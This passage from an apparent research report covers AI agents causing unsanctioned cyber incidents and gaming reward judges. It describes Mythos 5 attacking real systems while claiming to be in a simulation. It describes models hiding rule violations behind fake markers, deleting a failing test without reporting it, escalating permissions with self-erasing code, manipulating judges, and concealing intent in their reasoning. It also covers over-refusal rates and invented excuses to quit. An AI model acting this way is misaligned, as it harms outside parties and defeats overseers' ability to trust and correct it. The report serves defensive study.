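Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four failures with much higher stakes. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require a model to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that scan new packages.

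Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the reason for the model's actions and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on.

To test this, Anthropic showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably did. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. These figures are not fully comparable, because nobody asked the model this question during the incident and it often didn't address it. But Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems.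 The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers just after it committed to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The table includes results for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's.

| Model | Change in the replay | Result |
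|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit notice that the server was on the public internet | Never continued with its original plan, though 22% of replays included a search for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to act only on systems named in the task | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder had just appeared, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
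| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by reading information |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct instruction that access was prohibited | Stopped completely |

The two models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part, so more evidence that it was real made no difference. Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system but went ahead unless the evidence was unmistakable. So teaching a model to identify live systems might not have prevented either attack.

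The results for Mythos 5 also suggest that short training scenes are not enough. After a run of actions, the model tended to keep going, and an explicit reminder lost some of its effect within three turns. A developer could build matched pairs from the later stages of long tasks, changing the decisive fact after the agent has followed a plan for hundreds of steps.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that the false statement about internet access in the models' instructions may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. This is one defence of the models, but Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In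 the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

### Simulated replications

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so these rates do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

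The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 always described at least part of the situation as fake, such as the people it was dealing with. These statements do not guarantee that the models would have behaved properly in a real system, because Mythos 5 had said much the same during the real incident, when it was wrong.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in replications of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies. It recommends that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model says it is in a simulation.

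### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single cause. A classifier flagged milder forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. The most common form, in 42% of the flagged episodes, was an argument that the tests would not check for a violation. Claims that the situation wasn't real made up only 0.5%.

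A separate search found that in some tasks that required using websites and applications, models excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Some tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable, so the models tried other methods, such as guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The rate of such excuses on these tasks fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training.

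If rewards had been strengthening these habits, the rates should have risen, so Anthropic thinks training was not consistently encouraging them. But the classifiers could detect only reasoning that the model wrote down, and the link between these minor cases and the attack remains uncertain.

The evidence about what reduces biased reasoning is better. Anthropic altered existing tasks so that a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Each altered task and its original are close to a matched pair, because a single obstacle changes the right action from finishing to stopping.

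When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such environments but worried that they made the model lazy. It trained one version with them and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it after safety tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake and no longer believes they were a major cause of laziness.

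In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training and added a broader set of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the model with the added environments 2.8. The test used only 12 simulated scenarios, but the last two models both started from the same checkpoint.

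### Whether simulated training teaches that nothing is real

Nearly all of this training takes place in simulations, including the tasks meant to teach an agent to take real harm seriously. An agent that assumes every database is fake will be right throughout training. Even when a matched pair of tasks contrasts a "real" system with a simulated one, both are simulations, and a capable agent may notice. Anthropic considers it possible that its models learned to favour the conclusion that a situation is simulated when they are uncertain. The low rates for Mythos 5.1 on most of its tests suggest that the problem can be avoided even with simulated training.

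Developers can grade harmful acts as though they were real, however artificial the setting looks. They could build pairs of scenarios that differ only in how realistic they seem, with the same right action in both. The agent would then gain nothing by deciding that it was in a simulation. Permission should still matter, because an agent should wipe a disposable test machine when its user asks it to.

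A stricter policy is to treat every doubtful setting as real. Let s be the probability that the setting is simulated, B the value of finishing the task there, and H the harm if the setting is real. Compared with continuing, stopping is better when

(1 − s)H > sB

At one point before publishing the package, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. That puts s at 0.95, so it should have stopped if the harm would be more than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise would be good. When a questioner asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. At 1%, the threshold rises to 99 times, so an agent can justify much more harmful actions by arguing its estimate down.

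This caution leaves useful work undone. If 95% of doubtful settings are simulations, an agent that always stops will abandon 19 harmless tasks for each one it abandons in a real system. These could include security tests and rehearsals of risky software changes, which developers run in simulations so that nothing valuable is at risk. The agent loses less of this work if it skips only the steps that would be harmful in a real system. Investigating the setting can take many tokens and still produce the wrong answer. In another of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model used about 50,000 tokens trying to determine whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

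Clear instructions can remove some of this guesswork. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails. OpenAI reports that in AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

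Developers can also give the agent an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's incident and added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. But a model can misuse this option. In 18.6% of the Mythos 5 training episodes flagged for biased reasoning, the model had made up an excuse to give up.

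## Using model judges to reward careful conduct

Whether an action is reckless often depends on what happened earlier in the episode. For example, an administrator might run the same command that GPT-6 Astra used to write to the staging database on an ordinary day, but Astra's use was reckless because the system had just blocked the normal way of adding users. A test that checks whether the users were added would pass the agent, and a rule against database writes would also flag the administrator. The argument for a model judge is that only a reader of the whole record can connect the block with the workaround.

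Some of the best evidence for this comes from Li and Shi, who advise against training on such scores. On their airline customer-service tasks, some attempts followed every procedural rule but failed because the agent misjudged what the customer wanted. A model reviewing the attempts predicted these failures with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for rules based on the airline's policy. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the reviewer catches most failures and raises few false alarms.)

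### Turning a rubric into a reward

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's request, the agent's actions and the result of each tool call. It may also include the agent's reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself before it acts. The judge scores this record against a rubric, a list of what to look for. Anthropic uses a six-part rubric to test conduct on more than 100 coding tasks. One part covers destructive or irreversible actions, and another covers whether the agent reads files and checks its assumptions before acting. The rest cover following instructions, efficiency, adapting after a failure, and honesty about results. Because the rubric scores both efficiency and verification, an agent can't get full marks by checking everything. Anthropic keeps these tests separate from its training environments, but a training judge could use a similar rubric.

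Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for converting the answers into a reward. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, positive for good conduct and negative for bad. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't:

J = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|

The table applies this to an invented rubric for deleting old exports from a folder.

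| Conduct | Inspects the folder first (+2) | Reports accurately (+1) | Deletes unrelated files (−5) | Score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects, then deletes only the exports | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Inspects, finds no backup, stops and explains | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Does nothing | No | No | No | 0.625 |
| Deletes everything unseen, then admits it | No | Yes | Yes | 0.125 |

An agent that does nothing scores 0.625, because the formula gives credit for avoiding bad acts. The developer therefore also needs an outcome reward O, for example R = O + wJ, where w is the weight on the judge's score. If deletion counts as finishing the task, an agent that deletes everything receives 1 + 0.125w, while one that stops with an explanation receives w. Stopping gets the higher reward only if w is above about 1.14.

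A judge can score each step or the whole episode. Step scores can identify the bad action, as a path penalty does, but they take many more judge calls. A judge given one step at a time may also miss harm that builds up gradually.

### Training agents to act or refuse

Judges can also compare attempts instead of scoring each one alone. At Microsoft Research, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) built a training method on such comparisons, described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. At each turn the agent writes a plan and can add a separate safety check for possible harm, irreversible effects and changes to permissions. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool, which ends the episode with a written justification. Because refusal is an explicit action, training can encourage or discourage it directly.

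The agent attempts each task four times. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the full records two at a time, including the plans and safety checks, and picks the safer and more appropriate attempt or declares a tie. A win earns 1 and a tie 0.5, so each attempt collects between 0 and 3 points from its three comparisons. The full reward is

R = comparison points + format points − max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

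The agent earns up to 2 format points for output that software can parse. L is the number of tokens in a turn, so the last term discourages long turns. Finishing the task earns no separate reward and counts only if the judge takes it into account. Under the judge's instructions, the agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately but should not refuse benign ones, even if its tools fail. In ambiguous cases the judge should prefer helpful completion to refusal.

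Comparisons suit group-relative training because they can still rank four attempts that would all get the same absolute label. But a ranking doesn't show whether any attempt was acceptable, so if all four are reckless, the least reckless one still gets the highest score.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open models on about 2,000 simulated tasks and tested them on other benchmarks. AgentHarm pairs harmful requests with similar benign ones. Agent Security Bench tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions inserted into its prompt or a tool's output. It also includes ordinary tasks. Each cell in the table below shows the result before and after training.

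| Model | AgentHarm harm score | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

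For the first three models, training mostly corrected each model's main weakness. Qwen2.5 became less harmful, Qwen3-4B finished more tasks, and Phi-4 refused fewer benign requests. Phi-4 also became easier to attack, obeying malicious instructions in its prompt 28% of the time, up from 19%. Small differences may be due to chance, because the table shows only one training run per model. In six more runs with Qwen2.5, the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. The model completed 92% of ordinary tasks on average in those runs, so the fall to 84% was probably due to chance.

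Much of the benefit may come from having an explicit refusal step. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given the safety check and refusal tool without training, they went from refusing no harmful requests to refusing more than 90%, but they also began refusing 19% and 24% of benign ones. Qwen2.5 refused 87% of harmful requests when trained with the separate safety check and 59% when trained without it. Replacing comparisons with absolute labels lowered the rate from 87% to 79%, which is within the normal variation between runs, but made the agent clearly more vulnerable to instructions in tool outputs.

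These results are more informative about malicious requests than about recklessness. An agent about to delete the wrong machine during legitimate work should usually check or ask rather than refuse and end the episode. The closest test of this problem was PrivacyLens, which measures whether agents leak private information during legitimate tasks. Qwen2.5's leak rate fell from 32% to 26% after training, and the model became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but mostly because its answers became less helpful.

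The judge also made questionable choices. In one training run it preferred the first record it read in about 60% of comparisons, which added noise to the reward even though the order was random. In one published example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The answer based on a research file won with 2.5 points, but an outright refusal came second with 2, ahead of two general answers, even though the judge had been instructed to favour helpful completion.

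### OpenAI's alignment reward models

In August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI published a plan to use "alignment reward models" across the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. Reward models produce scores for training, and these are meant to identify and discourage unsafe behaviour. OpenAI wants them to work consistently across tasks, environments and stages of training. It also plans to set severity thresholds for when to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the training run, or fix it before the next one.

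In one of OpenAI's training episodes, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time directly. The grader rewarded it. A model judge reading the commands could have lowered that reward, even if no one had written a rule for this case.

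The plan does not specify how much the new scores will count or what evidence the reward models will receive. GPT-6 Astra, released the following month, had better results, but OpenAI had changed several parts of its training at once, so those results do not show whether such reward models help.

### How agents exploit judges

Training on a judge's scores can also strengthen conduct that only looks careful. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. In six of eight settings, a four-billion-parameter model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. Its score on a medical benchmark was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with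 it.

The model found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is a concern for judges of conduct, because a sentence like "I have verified the backup" normally accompanies careful work. Agents could learn to write the sentence without checking the backup.

An agent's stated reasoning can easily mislead a model judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 records of agents using websites but left the actions and results unchanged. This alone raised by up to 90% the rate at which judges wrongly passed an attempt. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style. The experiment didn't train agents to do this, so it doesn't show how often they would find this weakness themselves.

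Ordinary judging errors can have a similar effect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the scores with a panel of three leading models. In medicine, the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's several requirements. A conduct judge might likewise give an agent credit for "finds a backup and confirms it is current" when the agent only found a backup.

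A better judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for including too much. Training on a rubric that lists desirable checks could lead an agent to run as many as possible, much as Li and Shi's agents padded their episodes to earn rule-based credits.

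A commercial model has already shown signs of such behaviour. Anthropic reports that, during training, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes cited tools it had not used and misrepresented the results of other tools. In one task that prohibited macros (small automated scripts), the model used macros anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". In another, it had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test, then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

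An agent can also do harm where a judge does not check. An early version of Mythos Preview started a second agent and wrote a script that automatically approved that agent's permission requests. A judge that reads only the first agent's record would miss whatever the second one did. In another episode, the model gave itself extra permissions with code designed to delete itself after running, so comparing files at the end would not have found the code.

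Direct attacks on judges seem to be rarer. Anthropic found fewer than ten cases, all from an earlier version of the model. In these cases, after a judge had rejected the model's work several times, the model inserted instructions into the work to try to manipulate the judge. The attempts were crude, and Anthropic thinks they would fool few models.

### Penalties on written reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal why it acted, so it is tempting to penalise bad intentions that appear there. Mythos Preview once accidentally saw the answer to a problem and submitted it, reporting a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid suspicion. The submitted answer alone would not have shown this motive, but the model had written in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

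If a judge lowers the reward when an agent writes that it intends to cheat, the agent can recover the reward either by behaving honestly or by leaving that sentence out. Where cheating helps to finish the task, the agent gives up less reward by leaving the sentence out. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

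Developers can apply the same pressure without meaning to. Agarwal and colleagues' judge reads the safety checks, so well-phrased concern may earn points regardless of what the agent does next. Anthropic disclosed an incident that may have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning. Separately, it examined the false macro marker episode with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool's output described a trick to mislead a grader, but the model had not written about any such trick. Anthropic did not show that thoughts about the grader caused the behaviour, or that any earlier penalty had taught the model not to write them down.

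OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read models' reasoning and alert staff to serious problems. It found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive graders, so the reasoning currently gives these monitors useful evidence. A monitor that only alerts people puts less training pressure on the reasoning than one whose score feeds into the reward. If the alignment reward models also read the reasoning, training against those reward models could gradually make the monitors less effective.

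A judge that can't see the agent's reasoning may be unable to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate violation. This matters less for recklessness than for deception, because the commands show, for example, whether the agent inspected a folder before deleting it.

### Making judges harder to fool

*Gaming the Judge* recommends checking an agent's claims against observable evidence. If an agent says it verified a backup, the judge can look for the command and its result in a log that the agent cannot edit. Prompting judges to be more careful and giving them more computing time reduced manipulation but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's experience supports using protected logs. Its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message history, or to print misleading output, but none of the observed attempts to alter the record of their tool use changed the logs that OpenAI's graders read.

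A second judge that plays no part in training can show when the first has stopped being useful. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's performance on a separate benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer who watched only the training score would have kept training. The second judge needs to be stronger or at least different, and even that may not be enough, because the weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

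Developers can also change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step and scores every attempt at a task on the same remaining criteria, so that the scores stay comparable. Removing 30–50% of the rubric worked best, and scores from a stronger judge confirmed that the method reduced gaming. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. Both methods concern written answers, and dropping criteria at random would be risky if one of them covered a catastrophic action.

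Another option is to audit the judge in advance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare maths answers with a reference and sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone "{". They predicted which flaw a model would exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

A pattern's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of attempts per training step, p is how often the agent produces the pattern, and f is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose an agent falsely claims to have checked a backup in 2% of 256 attempts, and the judge accepts the claim 60% of the time. The exposure is about 3.1 rewarded lies per step. A lie that the judge accepts 95% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of attempts has an exposure of about 1.2, so the agent is likely to learn the less convincing lie first.

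In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward and therefore gets a large advantage. This suggests auditing the tasks that agents usually fail. But Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the model these patterns beforehand. Without that teaching, the model almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

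People can review samples too, though random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. In about 0.01% of training episodes, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions to download material that made its task easier. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have about a 10% chance of including one of these. Anthropic's automated review of training transcripts makes the search practical, but it relies on another model judge.

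The last safeguard is to limit the judge's weight, so that fooling it adds little reward. But if the developer caps w at 1 in the exports example, deleting everything earns 1.125 and stopping with an explanation earns 1, so the agent is rewarded more for recklessness even when the judge is right. A higher weight can make care the better-rewarded choice, but it also increases the reward for faking care. Developers can partly avoid this trade-off by having the outcome grader give no credit for finishing a task through a clear violation, though this again requires a detector they can trust.

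### Whether judges only move the problem

Li and Shi object that agents trained on a learned judge of compliance will game the judge instead. Their reviewing model predicted failures much better than the rules did, but it was useless as a source of reward. The average reward of agents trained on its criticism fell from 0.01 to zero, while that of agents trained on outcomes alone rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

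These experiments show that a judge that is good at finding problems can still be bad for training, but they are weaker evidence that agents game the judge. On the simpler customer-service tasks, where the self-judge had caught every violation, Li and Shi also tried a frozen copy that did not change as the agent learned. It failed in the same way, which they attribute to its false alarms. Since the judge still detected the violations, the agents had not succeeded by hiding them. The judge in all these tests was also the same small model as the agent. Agarwal and colleagues used a separate, more capable judge and got useful results, as did the researchers who trained a search agent with SafeSearch.

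Agents can also game rules, for example by using Python to do the same damage as a banned command. But a developer can read a rule and work out what it misses, while a judge's mistakes may depend on wording that nobody thought to test. Rules are also better for tracking details. Li and Shi's self-judge often missed that an agent had overwritten a file without reading it first, even with the rule in its instructions. A program can check that from the log, leaving the judge to assess whether the user would have wanted the file overwritten.

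## Rewarding agents for asking before high-stakes steps

An agent can often ask the user whether to overwrite a file, while a model judge has to infer what the user would have wanted. Some developers therefore want agents to do all the safe work themselves, stop just before a dangerous step and let the user decide.

An agent may need permission as well as information. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that has a separate action for requesting each. The agent uses "clarify" when it can't tell which of several things the user meant. It uses "call_user" when the next step, such as a payment or a deletion, has a consequence that it isn't entitled to accept for the user. Even when it is clear which photos a deletion would destroy, the agent may still need permission because the photos belong to someone else.

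Earlier research on asking for help dealt with agents that were already stuck. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise irreversible states, such as an object lying out of reach on the floor, and to call a person to reset the scene. On difficult tasks the robots needed only about 100 interventions in three million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. A software agent has to ask beforehand, because a person can pick up a fallen object but can't restore a deleted folder that had no backup.

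### The asking threshold

A question, like a check, is worthwhile when pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L. Here p is the chance that the action does harm, L is the loss if it does, and c is now the loss from interrupting the user. The rule assumes that the user always answers correctly. Interrupting a person is usually far more disruptive than running a read-only command, so the agent should look up whatever it can before it asks.

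If the penalty for asking, c, is 0.5, the agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 0.5% for a loss of 100, or 50% for a loss of 1. It should therefore ask about a 1% chance of deleting the only copy of a thesis (a loss of 100) but go ahead despite a 30% chance of misnaming a file (a loss of 1). One question can also cover several steps. Five deletions with an expected loss of 0.2 each don't justify separate questions, but their combined expected loss of 1 justifies a single question about all five.

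This rule treats permission purely as a way to avoid losses. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a reward that subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions and wrong actions, but it also forbids the agent to act whenever authorisation is unknown. The agent would therefore need to ask before making a payment the user hasn't authorised, even if the user would almost certainly agree. A developer could combine the two rules by applying the threshold only to actions that the user has already authorised in general terms.

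People also disagree about when an agent should ask. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students labelled 156 short scenarios according to whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. In 12 scenarios, the proposed action went beyond what the user had asked for, such as changing a calendar when asked only to review it. A majority of the students still favoured acting in eight of these. A single value of c or L will therefore not suit every user.

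### What a training environment needs

An agent learning when to ask needs a user to answer its questions. In training, another language model usually plays this user, following instructions the agent can't see. The simulated user must sometimes refuse. If it always agrees, asking never prevents a loss, and an agent penalized for each question will learn to stop asking. The refusals must also depend on the facts. For example, the simulated user might agree to delete a folder of old exports but refuse if the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts.

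The environment has to keep some of those facts from the agent, because a simulated user who volunteers everything gives it no reason to learn to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted a shopping test so that the request was only "Find me milks & creams." The simulated shopper had a dietary requirement, a package size and a price limit, and revealed them only if the agent asked. For risky situations on computers and phones, *VeriOS* (2025) pairs screenshots with the question the agent should ask and a predefined human answer. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents given faulty instructions tended to act rather than ask.

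Without a charge for interruptions, the agent could ask about everything. Zhang and colleagues measure the user's burden as

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)], over all questions q

Here e(q) is the effort of reading the question and w(q) is how avoidable it was. A model judge scores both between 0 and 1. A clear question about an unstated preference might have e = 0.1 and w = 0.1, for a cost of 1.2. A confusing question about a price already on the product page might have e = 0.6 and w = 0.9, for a cost of 2.5. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which took more effort, they agreed with the formula 75% of the time, excluding ties.

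Zhang and colleagues used this cost to evaluate eight existing models on customer-service tasks. Limiting the models to between one and three questions reduced the cost by 36–73%, and they kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned without a limit. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' results often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant information.

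A fixed limit on questions would be dangerous if it covered high-stakes confirmations, because an agent in these tests had to continue without asking once it reached its limit. Zhang and colleagues exempted any confirmation that the service's rules required, so an agent couldn't reach the limit by asking about preferences and then have to make a purchase without approval.

The size of the penalty for asking also matters. For example, suppose each unit of attention is valued at 0.03 of the reward for a perfectly completed task, so a question carries a penalty of 0.03 to 0.09. If a loss is as bad as one completed task is good, the probability of loss above which the agent should ask falls between 3% and 9%. With a penalty of 0.5, that threshold would be 50%.

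The agent should earn credit only for specific questions. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add. The cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so the vague question earned a high reward. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. An agent could similarly learn to ask "Shall I continue?" before deleting something, without mentioning that there is no backup. A developer could give credit only if the question names the action, its target and what the user could lose.

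*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds this kind of credit to group-relative training as a second advantage:

A = A(outcome) + β · A(question)

The second term rewards a question for the information gained from the answer, and β was 1 in the experiments. If no question in the group earns this reward, the term is zero and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. The researchers trained models with three billion and seven billion parameters to answer ambiguous questions, a task that involved no dangerous actions. GPT-4o simulated a user who knew what each question meant.

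Too much reward for asking would encourage needless questions. Even without any such reward, an agent may ask just to avoid risk, as when a coding model at the software company Cursor learned to ask questions to avoid penalties.

Simulated users also make mistakes. If one approves a deletion that its private instructions forbid, training would penalise the agent for trusting the answer. *AutoForge* (2025) uses a model judge to find episodes where the simulated user gave wrong information and excludes them from training.

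### Fixed habits and confirmation policies

The simplest rule is to ask before every action of a certain kind. One prompt in *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) requires a customer-service agent to list the exact details of any database change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A program can easily check whether the agent did this. But the rule requires the same confirmation for correcting an address as for cancelling an order, and if training makes it a permanent habit, a company that wants fewer questions may have trouble changing it.

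OpenAI instead trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, written instructions about which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI can therefore correct a flaw in the policy without retraining the model. It sets a general policy for high-risk actions, and developers who build products on its models can supply their own. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), developers' instructions take precedence over users', but neither can override OpenAI's own rules.

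A guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, suggests three levels of confirmation.

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The last step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before acting | Deleting data; sending a message; confirming a payment; installing newly downloaded software |
| Go ahead if the user's original request allowed it | Logging in to a site; uploading a file; moving or renaming files |

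The guide advises agents to finish as much safe work as possible before asking, and to group imminent risky actions into one question without including vague future steps. The question should explain each action and its risk. Text in a web page, email or tool output never counts as permission.

Under this policy, the agent would have asked before deleting virtual machines 5, 6 and 7. It would also have asked about machines 1, 2 and 3, even though the user had just told it to delete them. A written policy can still be too broad, but developers can correct it by editing a sentence.

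In OpenAI's tests of whether models ask for confirmation when they should, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for other actions. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, so there was little room for improvement. The results don't include how often the models asked needlessly.

OpenAI ran a harder test of GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces, with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default. The table shows the percentage of cases with each kind of unintended outcome.

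| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so Astra's training had a larger effect than the written instructions. The policy helped Sol most with transactions, perhaps because a payment is easy to recognise. An agent can leak data while doing something that looks routine, such as sharing a document with the wrong group, so it may fail to apply the policy.

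*DelegationBench* also suggests that models follow written rules better than they judge unclear cases. When a policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested were 97.3% to 100% accurate, with each type of decision weighted equally. In the main scenarios, which had no such policy, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most of the students would not have.

All ten models in the main study were less likely to take an action if it was irreversible, such as deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. The effect ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

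These figures come from models judging an action that someone else had proposed. When the same models had to carry out the task with simulated tools, they all asked less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models also had to come up with the action themselves, which may explain part of the drop. The drop is still a reason to train and test agents on complete tasks, because a model that judges a proposed deletion correctly may not stop to ask before deleting something itself.

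### Quitting when nobody can answer

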